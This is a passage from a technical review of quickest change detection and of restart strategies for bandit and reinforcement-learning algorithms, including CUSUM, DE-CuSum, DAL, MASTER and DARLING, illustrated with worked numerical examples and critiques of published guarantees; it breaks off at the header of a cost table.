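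Keskin and Zeevi drop the assumption that the seller knows the pattern of change. They distinguish all the information a seller has collected from the part that is still relevant. In a changing market, a seller should collect more information in total than in a fixed one, but should expect to have less that is still relevant at any moment.

### Limiting missed dangers instead of pricing them

All these calculations need a figure for the loss from undetected danger, and often nobody has a credible one. In *Risk-Aware Online Conformal State Probing*, Talli, Popovski and Simeone (2026) let the designer limit missed dangers instead. Their agent controls a remote system, such as a robot, and must use resources to probe the system's current state. They define an outage as a step at which the action the agent would choose without probing is worse than the best action by more than a set tolerance.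 The missed query error is the share of outages at which the agent did not probe. The designer sets a target α for this error, and the method tries to meet it with as few probes as possible.

At each step, the agent estimates the probability of an outage from its current beliefs. If the estimate is at or above a threshold, it probes. If not, it still probes with a small fixed probability ρ, which is a form of forced exploration. The threshold moves only when a probe uncovers an outage:

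- If the estimate had already triggered the probe, the threshold rises by ηα, where η sets the speed of adjustment.
- If the probe was a random one, the threshold falls by η(1 − ρ − α)/ρ.

With α = 0.3, ρ = 0.1 and η = 0.01, the rise is 0.003 and the fall is 0.06. The fall is much larger because random probes detect only about one in ten of the outages the estimate misses.

This rule has two useful properties for an agent at risk of false calm. First, clean probes do not change the threshold, so a long quiet period does not relax it, although the agent may still become more confident in its beliefs. Second, the rule does not depend on those beliefs being right. An agent whose model rules out danger will still make random probes, and each outage they uncover lowers the threshold, until even an estimate of zero triggers a probe.

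Talli and colleagues prove that, for any sequence of states, the missed query error stays below α plus a margin with a probability that the designer chooses. They tested the method in a simulated system with 30 states and four actions, averaging over 100 runs of 100,000 steps. It met an error target of 0.3 whether the agent's beliefs were accurate, overconfident or underconfident. The overconfident agent chose riskier actions, and the method compensated by probing more. A policy trained from scratch to act and probe at about the same rate had an error of up to 0.4.

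The margin shrinks only as outages accumulate, so the guarantee is weak when danger is rare. With the settings above and a probability of 95%, the margin is about 0.40 after 1,000 outages, which guarantees only that the agent misses no more than 70% of them. After 100,000 outages the margin is about 0.03. For an operator whose machine cracks once in several years, the guarantee would never become useful.

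A limit on the error rate can also require far more probing than the danger justifies. In the inspection example, the schedule with the lowest cost is to inspect every 10 steps. A danger is then present for 5.5 steps on average, including the step on which the operator finds it. The operator does not look on 4.5 of those steps, so the error rate is 82%. To reduce it to 30%, the operator would have to inspect on more than half of all steps, which would raise the cost from 0.20 to about 0.58 per step.

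## How few observations are enough to notice a change?

One perfect inspection is enough to tell whether the machine is cracked, but many probes are less reliable. Suppose the operator has a cheap gauge that shows a warning on 10% of checks when the machine is sound and on 40% when it is cracked. One warning is weak evidence of a crack, because a sound machine also produces one in every ten checks on average. The operator needs a rule for deciding when warnings have become too frequent to be chance. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) reviews the theory of such rules.

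### Adding up the evidence

The best-known rule is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which E. S. Page proposed in 1954. It keeps a score W that starts at zero and changes with each observation x:

new W = max(0, old W + ln[f₁(x) / f₀(x)]),

where f₀(x) and f₁(x) are the probabilities of x in the old and new regimes. The rule declares a change when W reaches a threshold.

A cracked machine is four times as likely as a sound one to produce a warning, so each warning adds ln 4, or 1.39, to W. It is two thirds as likely to produce a clean reading, so each clean reading subtracts 0.41. Before the crack, W tends to fall by an average of 0.23 per check, and the floor keeps it near zero. After the crack, W rises by an average of 0.4 × 1.39 − 0.6 × 0.41, or 0.31 per check.

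The floor at zero stops a good record from delaying the alarm. Without it, 1,000 checks of a sound machine would lower the score to about −226, and the operator would then need about 730 checks of a cracked machine to bring it back to zero. UCB1 has a similar problem when it averages payoffs over its whole record.

The threshold depends on how many false alarms the operator will accept. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) explain in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* that a threshold of ln N keeps false alarms at least N observations apart on average. For N = 1,000 the threshold is 6.9, and a score rising by 0.31 per check reaches it in about 22 checks. Starting from zero, the score can reach it in as few as five checks if all five give warnings. With this gauge, false alarms would be more than 5,000 checks apart on average, well above the guaranteed 1,000.

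The average gain of 0.31 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and old regimes, the same measure of evidence that Garivier and Moulines used. When false alarms must be very rare, no rule can have a worst-case average delay much below the threshold divided by this divergence. Because the threshold is a logarithm, the delay grows slowly as the guarantee against false alarms gets stricter. Going from one false alarm per thousand checks to one per million only doubles the delay, to about 44 checks.

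### From checks to elapsed time

A delay of 22 checks is 22 steps only if the operator checks at every step.

| Schedule | Threshold | Average time to detect the crack | Guaranteed average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 6.9 | 22 steps | 1,000 steps |
| Every ten steps | 6.9 | 220 steps | 10,000 steps |
| Every ten steps | 4.6 | 150 steps | 1,000 steps |
| Ever longer intervals, crack at step 10,000 | 6.9 | 146,000 steps | Effectively unlimited |

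An operator who checks less often also has fewer chances of a false alarm, so they can lower the threshold and recover some of the lost time, as in the third row.

In the last row, checks become rarer in the same way as UCB1's visits to the worse café, with about 8 ln t checks by step t. For the operator to make another 22 checks, t must grow by a factor of e^(22/8), or 15.6. If a crack appears at step 10,000, the operator detects it at around step 156,000, and if it appears at step 100,000, at around step 1.56 million. The delay is much shorter when checks become rarer more slowly. If the operator checks with probability 1/√t, it makes about one check per hundred steps at step 10,000, and 22 checks take only about 2,300 steps.

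Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli (2021), in *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations*, give a general condition that separates these cases. For detection to work well, the total evidence after a change must grow faster than the logarithm of the time elapsed. They consider changes that fade, so that each observation is less informative than the last. If an agent checks at a rate proportional to 1/t, the evidence per step also shrinks, even though each check remains equally informative.

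### A running probability of change

CUSUM makes no assumption about when the change will happen. Albert Shiryaev's Bayesian version, from 1963, assumes that it happens with a known probability h at each step, and it tracks the probability p that it has already happened. Each step has two parts:

q = p + (1 − p)h

new p = qL / (qL + 1 − q),

where L is 4 for a warning and 2/3 for a clean reading. The first line allows for a change since the last step, and the second takes account of the reading. The rule declares a change when p reaches a threshold. If the assumptions hold, no other rule has a shorter average delay for the same probability of a false alarm.

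When h is 0.01, a long run of clean readings lowers p to about 2% but no further, because at that level each step adds as much to p as a clean reading removes. Four warnings in a row then raise p to 90%.

### When the new regime is unknown

Both rules require an estimate of how often a cracked machine produces a warning, and a wrong estimate can make them ineffective. If the true rate is 20% instead of the assumed 40%, the CUSUM score falls by an average of 0.05 per check after the crack, so the operator gets an alarm only by chance. The score tends to fall whenever the true rate is below about 23%.

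The generalized likelihood ratio (GLR) test estimates the new warning rate from the readings, so the rate does not have to be set in advance. For every possible change date, the test finds the rate that best fits the readings since then and scores how much better that rate explains them than the old rate does. It then uses the highest score. If 20 of the last 80 checks gave a warning, the best-fitting rate for those checks is 25%, and the score is 7.4. The CUSUM increments for the same checks, with the rule set for 40%, add up to only 3.4.

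Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that, for a broad class of distributions, a GLR test detects a change nearly as quickly as a rule that is given the new regime in advance, provided false alarms are very rare. But the test must usually recheck old readings at each step, while CUSUM needs only its last score and the new reading. Some versions reduce the computation by rechecking only a limited window of readings.

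A simpler option is to prepare for the change that would be hardest to detect. *Robust Quickest Change Detection with Cost-Efficient Experiment Design and Unknown Post-Change Model* (Lubenia and Banerjee, 2026) does this for an agent with several possible tests. If the operator knows only that a crack raises the warning rate to at least 20%, they can set CUSUM for 20%. Detection then takes about 155 checks if the rate is 20%. If the rate is 40%, it takes about 33 checks, compared with 22 for an operator who knew this in advance.

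### Skipping observations without losing track

An operator who can make only a limited number of checks can make them when they are most likely to matter. *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection with On-Off Observation Control* (Banerjee and Veeravalli, 2011) adds a second, lower threshold to Shiryaev's rule. The resulting rule, now known as DE-Shiryaev, declares a change when p passes the upper threshold, takes another observation when p is between the two, and skips the observation when p is below the lower one. With no reading to take into account during a skip, p rises by (1 − p)h per step until it reaches the lower threshold again.

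Suppose h is 0.01, the lower threshold is 10% and p has just reached it. A clean reading lowers p to 7.5%, so the operator skips three steps while p climbs back. A warning instead raises p to 33%, so the operator checks again at the next step. The length of each pause therefore depends on the evidence, whereas a fixed interval suits perfect inspections.

A detector can skip many observations before a change and still notice it almost as quickly. In simulations with normally distributed readings and a false-alarm probability of 1 in 10,000, Banerjee and Veeravalli could omit about 25% of the observations before the change with almost no extra delay, and up to 70% if they accepted 10% more delay. Veeravalli and Banerjee's review similarly reports delay within 10% of the full-sampling rule on less than half the observations. Very sparse sampling can cause much longer delays. In one setting,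 the average delay was 30 steps with observations on only 7.5% of the steps before the change, compared with roughly 13 with full sampling.

The value of h is often unknown. *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection in Minimax Settings* (Banerjee and Veeravalli, 2012) therefore introduces DE-CuSum, which uses the CUSUM score instead of a probability. The score can fall below zero, and when it does, DE-CuSum stops sampling. The score then rises by a fixed amount μ per step, and sampling resumes when it reaches zero. Stronger evidence against a change pushes the score further down, which makes the pause longer.

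With the gauge and μ = 0.1, a clean reading lowers the score from zero to −0.41, and the operator pauses for five steps. After a warning followed by four clean readings, the score is −0.24 and the pause lasts three steps. Before the crack, the operator checks on about 26% of steps. The average delay is about 33 steps, compared with 22 for an operator who checks at every step.

An operator who checked on a random 26% of steps would need more than 80 steps to notice the change. Random skipping discards the same share of observations after the change as before it, whereas DE-CuSum skips mostly while the machine is sound. Once warnings become frequent, the score stays above zero and the pauses end. In their simulations, Banerjee and Veeravalli also found that DE-CuSum did considerably better than random skipping when both used half the observations. Sampling half the time added little delay,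 and sampling a quarter of the time added about six steps. This extra delay barely changed when they made false alarms rarer.

Both rules always return to sampling because each skipped step brings them closer to the next observation. An agent that has converged on a fixed model of the world lacks this prompt to resume sampling because its h is effectively zero.

A very small h is almost as bad. If the operator in the DE-Shiryaev example believed that h was 0.0001, one clean reading would lead to a pause of about 340 steps instead of three. In DE-CuSum, the designer chooses μ to fix the share of steps sampled, so a long quiet spell cannot reduce μ.

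Pauses may also need a limit. In the DE-CuSum example, each gauge reading is weak evidence, so no pause exceeds five steps. If a single observation can be extremely strong evidence that no change has occurred, it can cause an extremely long pause, and a change might occur just after the pause begins. The worst-case delay by Lorden's measure is then infinite. The designer can prevent this by limiting how far the DE-CuSum score can fall.

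An agent can use a less accurate check instead of not checking at all. Lubenia and Banerjee (2025), in *Quickest Change Detection with Cost-Constrained Experiment Design*, consider an agent with a motion sensor and a video sensor that is more accurate but costs more to use. Their rule uses the video sensor when the score is at or above zero and the motion sensor when it is below. The detection delay stays within a constant of the delay from using the video sensor all the time.

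### Changes that are hard or impossible to detect

Small shifts take many observations to detect. If a crack raised the warning rate from 10% to only 15%, the average evidence per check would be 0.012, and even a CUSUM rule set for that rate would need more than 500 checks on average. Single runs can differ greatly from these averages. Xie and colleagues show a run in which the average reading rose by a tenth of a standard deviation and CUSUM detected the rise after 60 observations. But their threshold was only 2, and a threshold of 1 would have produced a false alarm long before the change.

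A gradual change produces little evidence at first. Suppose the warning rate rises steadily from 10% to 40% over 300 checks. The rate stays below 23% for about the first 126 checks, so a CUSUM score tuned to detect a 40% rate still tends to fall. Liang and colleagues handle changes that develop over time by comparing recent readings with the expected course of the change. If that course is partly unknown, they use a GLR version. Their approach works better for an epidemic, where cases multiply and evidence builds up increasingly fast, than for a slow drift that levels off while it is still small.

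All the examples so far also assume that the operator knows how the machine behaves when nothing is wrong. Huang and Veeravalli (2025), in *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability*, analyse a GLR test that has to estimate the old regime as well as the new one. It compares the average reading before and after each possible time of change. Their guarantee requires an initial period without a change. The required length of that period and the guaranteed limit on the detection delay are both proportional to 1/Δ², where Δ is the difference between the two averages.

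For the gauge, Δ is 0.3. If the operator accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm in 10,000 checks, the formula requires about 3,100 checks of a sound machine, after which the test is guaranteed, with high probability, to detect a change within about 3,100 more. Real delays may be much shorter. *Sequential Change Detection for Learning in Piecewise Stationary Bandit Environments* (2025), which develops such tests for bandit algorithms, reports that its theoretical limits are looser when both regimes are unknown. An operator who stops after twenty early checks has hardly any baseline to compare with later readings. An operator whose machine was already cracked at the start would mistake its readings for normal.

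An agent monitoring several data streams also has to choose which one to observe. *Learning Where to Look* (2026) compares rules for making this choice when a change affects only some of the streams. A greedy rule could keep observing a stream that had changed only mildly, and so gather evidence slowly. Taking the streams in turn did better, although it used a fixed share of observations on streams that had not changed. A rule with an exploration bonus like UCB1's detected the change faster than both.

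None of these tests can detect a change in something the agent never measures. The 2025 paper by Lubenia and Banerjee assumes that every available test can reveal the change, and DE-CuSum resumes sampling only from the source it already uses. If the gauge is attached to one part and the crack is in another, the warning rate stays at 10%, and the machine's daily output would not help detect the crack either.

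## How do learning algorithms keep watch and start again?

A change detector needs fresh observations, but a good exploration rule soon stops collecting them from options that look worse. Algorithms for changing environments solve this in one of two ways. Some let old evidence expire, so the agent becomes uncertain again about options it has dropped. Others combine a standard learner with scheduled probes and a change detector, and restart the learner when the detector signals a change.

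### Letting evidence expire

Sliding-window UCB, which Garivier and Moulines introduced, is a version of UCB1 that forgets everything older than τ steps. For payoffs between 0 and 1, its index is

index = average payoff in the last τ steps + √(ξ ln(min(t, τ)) / n),

where n is the number of times the agent has tried the option in those τ steps and ξ is a constant of about 1/2.

In UCB1, n can only grow, but here it falls each time an old try leaves the window, which raises the bonus. When the last try leaves, n is zero and the bonus is infinite, so the agent must try the option again, however bad it once looked. No option can therefore go untried for much longer than τ steps.

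In practice the agent usually returns sooner. Suppose the worker uses a window of 100 days, ξ is 1/2 and café B is worse than café A by 0.5. The two cafés' indices are equal when about 5 of the last 100 lunches were at B, so she eats there about once every 19 days for as long as she follows the rule. Over 10,000 days without a change, she loses about 270 this way, roughly as much as she lost with the coin-tossing rule.

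Discounted UCB, which Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári proposed in 2006, forgets gradually. A payoff from s steps ago has a weight of γ^s, where γ is slightly less than 1. The index is

index = weighted average payoff + 2√(ξ ln N / n),

where n is now the total weight of the agent's tries of the option and N is the total weight of all its tries. With γ at 0.99, a payoff loses half its weight in 69 steps. If the agent leaves an option alone, n shrinks by 1% per step and the bonus doubles about every 138 steps. UCB1's bonus also grows while an option goes untried, but only as the square root of a logarithm.

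To choose the window, one has to know something about the changes. Garivier and Moulines prove that the expected number of times sliding-window UCB picks a given option when it isn't the best is at most about

C × T ln τ / τ + τ × Υ,

where Υ is the number of changes in T steps and C depends on how far the option trails the best one. The first term is the cost of trying worse options again in every window, and the second is the cost of relying on outdated payoffs after each change. The best window balances the two, much as the best inspection interval balances the cost of inspections against that of undetected danger. It is

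τ = 2√(T ln T / Υ),

or about 430 steps for two changes in 10,000. With this window, regret grows like √(ΥT ln T), which is within a factor of √(ln T) of the best possible rate when the number of changes stays fixed.

The designer therefore needs to know both T and Υ in advance. If changes instead arrive at a steady rate r per step, the suggested window is 2√(−ln r / r), which is 74 steps when r is 0.004. As the assumed rate approaches zero, the window grows without limit and the rule becomes UCB1, so the method gives no protection when a changing world is wrongly assumed to be fixed. Besson and colleagues describe a way to avoid choosing a window, which is to run several copies with different windows and learn which one to follow, but it does not achieve the best possible regret.

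### Adding a detector

A learner that continually forgets old evidence performs worse than it could when the environment is stable. A learner with a change detector can keep all its evidence until it detects a change, but it still needs forced exploration to check the options it has stopped choosing.

Monitored UCB, or M-UCB, which Cao and colleagues published in 2019, is a simple example. It takes the most recent w payoffs from an option and compares the average of the first half with that of the second. If the two averages differ by more than a threshold, it discards the records of all options and starts again. It also keeps trying every option on a fixed schedule. To set it up, the designer needs to know the size of the smallest change worth detecting, as well as T and Υ, which determine how much forced exploration to schedule.

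GLR-klUCB, which Besson and colleagues introduced in 2019, requires less information in advance. It combines klUCB, a refinement of UCB1 that usually performs better, with a GLR test, which estimates the size of a change from the data. When changes are few and large, it comes close to the best possible regret, even when the number of changes isn't specified beforehand. But its regret bound is inversely proportional to the square of the smallest change, so the bound is a hundred times larger for a change of 0.1 than for a change of 1.

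After an alarm, the algorithm can restart globally, discarding the records of every option, or locally, discarding only the record in which the change appeared. Huang and colleagues point out that local restarts had no clear advantage in earlier tests and sometimes did worse, although discarding fewer records seems less wasteful.

AdSwitch, which Auer and colleagues published in 2019, also doesn't need to know the number of changes. It eliminates options that look worse but occasionally retests one. For each retest, it picks a possible size of change, Δ, at random and tries the option about 1/Δ² times in a row, enough to tell whether a change of that size has occurred. Huang and colleagues note that AdSwitch requires much more computation than GLR-klUCB and has done worse in experiments than algorithms designed for fixed environments.

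### Detection Augmented Learning, step by step

Each of these algorithms pairs one particular learner with one particular detector. In 2025, Huang and colleagues showed how to combine almost any learner with almost any detector in ordinary bandit problems. Detection Augmented Learning (DAL), by Gerogiannis and colleagues, extends this approach to problems with very many or infinitely many actions.

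The designer supplies a learner made for a fixed world, a detector, a short list of N covering actions, and a probing frequency α_k for use after k − 1 restarts. At each step, DAL does the following:

1. It finds its position in the current cycle. Cycles begin after the latest restart, and each lasts N/α_k steps, rounded up.
2. In the first N steps of a cycle, it takes the covering actions one after another and adds each result to that action's record.
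3. After each of these probes, it runs the detector on the updated record. If the detector declares a change, DAL resets the learner, erases all the records, raises k by one and begins a new cycle.
4. In the rest of the cycle, the learner chooses the actions and learns from their results.

The learner never receives the results of the probes, and its internal clock stops during them. It therefore behaves exactly as it would in a fixed world, so Gerogiannis and colleagues can reuse existing proofs about its regret. The separation also wastes evidence that the learner could have learned from.

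The covering actions must together reveal every change that the designer wants to detect. They have to include every action unless the payoffs have some structure, in which case the list can be much shorter. Suppose the worker's café offers soup or salad, followed by pie or fish, and her enjoyment of a lunch is the sum of her enjoyment of its two dishes. She needs to monitor only three of the four possible lunches: soup and pie, soup and fish, and salad and pie. The value of the fourth, salad and fish, equals the second plus the third minus the first, so it cannot change unless one of the others does.

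She could taste every dish and still miss a change. If she monitored only soup with pie and salad with fish, and the soup got better while the pie got worse by the same amount, neither lunch would change in value, and she would miss that soup with fish had improved. DAL therefore uses a set of linearly independent actions, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, and actions are added until every remaining one is a weighted sum of those in the set. For 100 actions described by ten numbers each, ten are enough.

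If one action reveals several payoffs, the list can be shorter still. In one of the tests, twelve options were arranged in a ring and each choice also revealed the payoffs of both neighbours, so four actions covered all twelve. For a continuous range of actions, the designer uses a grid, but if the grid is too coarse, the algorithm can miss changes between its points.

DAL usually records only rewards, so running the machine on a schedule would not reveal a crack. DAL's list of actions would have to include an inspection, and its records would have to include the result.

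### The guarantee and its conditions

The prescribed probing frequency, when the agent's situation is the same at every step, is

α_k = √(kN) / (2√T × ln²T).

Probing more often loses more reward in every quiet period but shortens the delay in detecting a change, and the formula balances the two. The probing rate increases with k because the number of restarts so far serves as an estimate of how often the world changes. DAL therefore doesn't need to be given the number of changes, although k does not rise when the detector misses one.

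If there are M changes and the learner's regret over n steps in a fixed world is at most R(n), DAL's regret grows no faster, apart from logarithmic factors, than

(M + 1) × R(T / (M + 1)) + D × √(N(M + 1)T),

where D is the largest possible loss from one choice. The first term is what the learner would lose if somebody restarted it at the exact moment of every change. The second covers the probes and the delays in detection. For a learner whose regret grows like √n, both terms grow like √((M + 1)T).

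The theorem mainly requires that every change shift the average reward of at least one covering action by some minimum amount, and that the changes be far enough apart. If the detector needs m observations of a covering action before a change and ℓ observations after it, the first change must come after more than m cycles. Each later change must come at least ℓ + m cycles after the previous one, which leaves ℓ cycles to detect the previous change and m cycles to prepare for the next.

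These cycles turn out to be extremely long. Most of the experiments of Gerogiannis and colleagues lasted 50,000 steps, and their problems with 100 actions described by ten numbers needed ten covering actions. The natural logarithm of 50,000 is 10.82 and its square is 117.1, so

α₁ = √10 / (2 × 223.6 × 117.1) ≈ 0.00006.

One cycle therefore lasts 10/α₁, or about 165,600 steps, more than three times as long as the experiment. DAL would take the ten covering actions once at the start and never return to them. A detector that compares earlier with later results needs at least two observations of an action, so it could never raise an alarm. The cycle would become shorter than 50,000 steps only after ten restarts, and DAL restarts only after an alarm.

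Using base-10 logarithms would hardly help. The cycle would last about 31,200 steps, enough for only two observations of each covering action. With natural logarithms and ten covering actions, an experiment would have to last about 1.7 million steps before a second round of probes began, and a billion steps would include about twelve rounds. The logarithmic factors that the theorem leaves out are therefore decisive in a practical run, although they are negligible in an infinitely long one.

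The experiments avoided this problem by using a different version of DAL. When the set of actions was finite, its detector also monitored the results of the learner's own choices. Gerogiannis and colleagues note that this version often detects a change before a cycle of probes is complete. Because the cycles were so long, nearly all the detector's evidence in those experiments must have come from the learner's own choices.

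They also state that the modification leaves the algorithm's theoretical properties intact. But their proof requires that the probes alone determine the restarts, and they list guarantees for this kind of monitoring among the open problems. The separation condition also could not hold in these experiments, because it would rule out any change in the first 165,600 steps.

### How DAL performed

Gerogiannis and colleagues tested DAL in nine bandit settings, running each test 15 times. Changes came at random times, averaging about 9, 76 or 660 in 50,000 steps. DAL had lower regret than all its competitors, including some that were given information about the changes in advance. Its lead was largest when changes were rare, because it missed more of them when they were frequent. It also came first or close to first on nine real datasets, which included stock prices, clinical trials and clicks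 on news articles.

These are good results for practical use, but they hardly test for false calm. Each simulated change redrew the values behind the payoffs, so the payoff from the learner's current action nearly always changed. A detector that monitored only the learner's own results would therefore usually have had evidence of the change. A change is harder to detect when it affects only an action the learner has stopped taking.

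Restarting suits abrupt changes better than fast drift. In another experiment, where the payoffs moved a small random distance at every step, Gerogiannis and colleagues compared DAL with WeightUCB, which gives recent observations more weight. They gave WeightUCB the true amount of variation in each run. They tested both algorithms in three settings where payoffs depend on a weighted sum of an action's features, with 30 runs for each speed of drift.

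When the drift was slowest, WeightUCB had 7.3 times DAL's regret in one setting and 3.4 times in another. As the drift got faster, WeightUCB began to outperform DAL in two of the three settings and came within 3–4% of it in the third. Under slow drift, the environment is nearly constant over a short period, so DAL can learn from its recent observations and restart once the shift has accumulated. Fast drift can make those observations useless before the detector has enough evidence to raise an alarm.

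DAL can also learn which probes to make instead of taking the covering actions in turn. Gerogiannis and colleagues adapted the exploration-bonus rule from *Learning Where to Look* to do this. The adapted rule still takes every covering action once in each block of probes, then spends the rest of the block on those with the highest index. The index combines the evidence per observation so far with a bonus for uncertainty.

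For this comparison, the detector used only the probes. There were about 9 changes in the shortest runs and 16 in the longest.

| Steps | Regret, probes in turn | Regret, learned choice | Changes detected, in turn | Changes detected, learned choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 3,055 | 3,083 | 5.1 | 6.3 |
| 200,000 | 8,176 | 7,775 | 9.5 | 10.1 |
| 500,000 | 13,975 | 12,251 | 11.2 | 12.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 20,989 | 18,320 | 13.1 | 13.9 |

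The learned choice also shortened the average delay for detected changes, from 1,624 steps to 1,030 in the shortest runs and from 7,482 to 3,288 in the longest. The shorter delay did not reduce regret in the shortest runs. The prescribed schedule could not have produced any detections in 50,000 steps, so these runs must have used more frequent probes. Even so, the detector missed nearly half of the changes in the shortest runs when probes were taken in turn.

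### MASTER and its silent alarm

In 2021, Chen-Yu Wei and Haipeng Luo published MASTER, an algorithm that was supposed to adapt almost any learner to a changing environment without advance information about how often it changes. It applied to reinforcement learning as well as bandits, and its regret bound grew at the best possible rate.

MASTER probes by running fresh copies of the learner. It divides time into blocks whose lengths are powers of two. At the start of each block, it randomly schedules copies of many lengths. At each step, the shortest copy scheduled for that step acts while the others wait. In the simplest case, a copy of length a gets each available slot in a block of length b with probability √(a/b). In a block of 1,024 steps, each single step has a 1 in 32 chance of getting its own copy, and each 256-step slot has a 1 in 2 chance. Short copies can reveal large changes quickly,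 and long ones can reveal small changes.

Each copy also produces an optimistic estimate of the best reward available, and MASTER uses two tests to compare rewards with these estimates. It restarts if a copy earns much more than an earlier estimate allowed, which suggests that something has improved, or if rewards fall far short of the estimates, which suggests that something has got worse.

Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, showed that the thresholds for these tests are too high to be of use. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the average gap between rewards and estimates cannot exceed 1. The threshold for the first test is at least

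54 × (log₂T + 1) × ln T / √T,

and the threshold for the second is a third as high. For a run of 100,000 steps they come to about 35 and 12, so neither test can ever trigger a restart.

By this formula, the first test cannot work in runs shorter than 1.24 billion steps, while the second could in principle work from about 80 million. These figures assume the most favourable conditions. With the settings Wei and Luo proposed for a two-armed bandit, the minimum is 143 billion steps. MASTER's regret bound is also uninformative for runs of up to 4 × 10¹⁴ steps, because it is larger than the loss from choosing the worst option every time.

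Gerogiannis and colleagues confirmed this in simulations with five options and runs of up to 100,000 steps, repeated 4,000 times. MASTER never declared a change, whether there were ten changes or more than three thousand. It performed about as well as a learner that restarted at random with a 5% probability at each step. A random restarter tuned using the frequency of changes consistently performed better than MASTER.

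The same simulations include a case close to false calm. In the first column of the table below, each change altered a random number of options by 0.1 to 0.4. In the second, only the worst option changed, and it became the best by 0.005 to 0.05. Both cases had about ten changes per run.

| Algorithm | Declared changes, random options | Declared changes, worst option becomes best |
|---|---|---|
| MASTER | 0 | 0 |
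| GLR-klUCB, with forced exploration | 8.9 | 1.5 |
| klUCB with a GLR test, no forced exploration | 8.2 | 1.3 |
| UCB1 with a GLR test, no forced exploration | 9.2 | 3.8 |

All three detectors missed most of the changes confined to the worst option, partly because these changes were small, which also limits the harm from missing them. UCB1 detected the most even though it had no forced exploration, probably because its larger bonus makes it try close competitors more often. Forced exploration matters more when a dropped option trails by a wide margin and the learner would otherwise almost never try it again.

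According to *DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026), the proof of MASTER's regret bound also contains an error. MASTER decides at random which copies to schedule at the start of a block. The proof then considers only moments when the block is still running, and assumes that a copy is as likely to start at such a moment as it was when the block began. But a scheduled copy can trigger a test and end the block, so the probability can be different in blocks that are still running. Similarly, if a player tosses a coin repeatedly and heads usually ends the game, heads will make up less than half of the tosses in games that have lasted ten tosses.

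Dropping the condition that the block is still running does not fix the proof, and Gerogiannis and colleagues doubt there is an easy fix. The bound remains unproved, though it may still be true.

### From options to states

The 2026 paper introduces DARLING, an algorithm that applies DAL's approach to reinforcement learning, where each action affects both the agent's reward and the state it moves to next. Either effect can change. For example, a door may start to lead to a different room without any immediate change in the reward for opening it.

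The agent acts in episodes with a fixed number of steps. In most episodes, an ordinary learner chooses the actions and learns from the results. At regular intervals, DARLING runs a probing episode, choosing every action at random and using the results only to detect changes. It keeps a record of rewards for each combination of state, action and step in the episode. For each such combination and each possible next state, it keeps another record, adding a 1 if the agent went to that state and a 0 if it did not. When a detector finds a shift in any record, DARLING finishes the episode, resets the learner and erases all the records.

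The number of records grows quickly. A nine-by-nine grid with four actions and episodes of 20 steps has 6,480 reward records and 524,880 records of next states. Over 50,000 episodes, the prescribed schedule allows about 77 probing episodes, one in every 651. Each step has 324 combinations of state and action, so the average combination gets about a quarter of an observation in the whole run, though each of the four actions in the starting state gets about 19 observations at the first step. Probes this sparse could reveal a change near the start but would almost never reveal one far away.

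Under its assumptions, DARLING's regret provably grows at the best possible rate, apart from logarithmic factors. Gerogiannis and colleagues tested it in ten environments over 50,000 episodes, with up to about 660 changes on average. It earned more reward than every competitor whenever the changes were abrupt. They point out that almost all of these tests violated those assumptions, so the results are evidence that the method works more widely than the theorem guarantees. The results do not show that it can detect changes in rarely visited states.

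The main new assumption, reachability, is that random actions lead to every state, at every step of the episode, with at least some minimum probability p. No environment with more than one state literally meets this condition at the first step, because the agent can only be in its starting state. The assumption is there to limit the expected wait for observations. With A actions, the chance of observing a particular action in a particular state in one probing episode can be as low as p/A, so the expected wait for a given number of observations grows like A/p. If p is zero, its record stays empty.

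Random probing may reach a state too rarely to detect a change there. Suppose a corridor is ten steps long, and at each step one of two actions moves the agent forward while the other ends the attempt. Random actions lead to the far end once in 1,024 probing episodes on average, so observing one particular action there twenty times would take about 41,000 probing episodes. A trained learner may reach the far end in every ordinary episode, but DARLING's detector does not use the learner's observations. A change there could reduce the learner's reward every time without causing an alarm.

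An agent cannot visit every state if there are infinitely many. An earlier algorithm for this case assumed that every state had at least some fixed positive probability of coming next, which is impossible because the probabilities would add up to more than 1. DARLING instead requires that each combination of state and action be described by d known numbers, and that rewards and transition probabilities depend linearly on those numbers. As with the four lunches, a change must then show up in at least one of d suitably chosen combinations, so the agent needs to monitor only those. The theorem assumes that, at every step of an episode, random actions produce each of these combinations with a probability of at least 1/(2d).

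DARLING doesn't know which combinations these are, so after each restart it is supposed to act at random for a while and then pick the ones it has encountered most often. With four actions, ten-step episodes and d equal to 10, this search would take about 31,600 of the 50,000 episodes. For the experiments, Gerogiannis and colleagues skipped the search and selected combinations directly from their descriptions, and found that the choice made little difference to performance. If no suitable set exists, however, there will be some changes that no algorithm can detect.

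## When does renewed exploration cost more than it saves?

An agent that restarts has to relearn some of what it already knew. Suppose the worker in the two-café example has followed UCB1 for 10,000 days and correctly prefers café A, where lunches are better than B's by 0.5 on average. Without a false alarm, she will eat at B about once in the next 1,000 days. If a false alarm makes her discard her records, she will eat there about 55 times in the same period and lose about 27 in total lunch value, with no benefit. With nine worse cafés instead of one, she would lose about nine times as much.

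A restart after a real change can be wasteful too. If only B's lunches have changed, the worker discards correct knowledge about A along with outdated knowledge about B. Some probes also do harm. For example, an inspector who has to take a machine apart may break it.

Keskin and Zeevi analyse a pricing policy that discards all past sales data whenever it detects a change. They trace its losses to late detection, false alarms, estimation errors and the price tests themselves.

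### When a more sensitive detector stops paying

Suppose a restart costs R whether or not anything has changed, and a missed change costs M. Catching a change then saves M − R, while a false alarm costs R. Making the detector more sensitive pays as long as

extra false alarms per extra change caught < (M − R) / R.

Suppose a restart loses R = 100 units of reward and a missed change loses M = 500. The agent can then tolerate up to four false alarms for each extra change it catches. If M is less than R, the agent should never restart.

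In the table, an agent runs 1,000 tests, 50 of which follow a change, and it has only one test to catch each change. The test score is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0 if nothing has changed or 3 if something has. The agent restarts when the score exceeds a threshold, and M is 500.

| Threshold | False alarms | Missed changes | Total cost if R = 100 | Total cost if R = 20 |
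|---|---|---|---|---|
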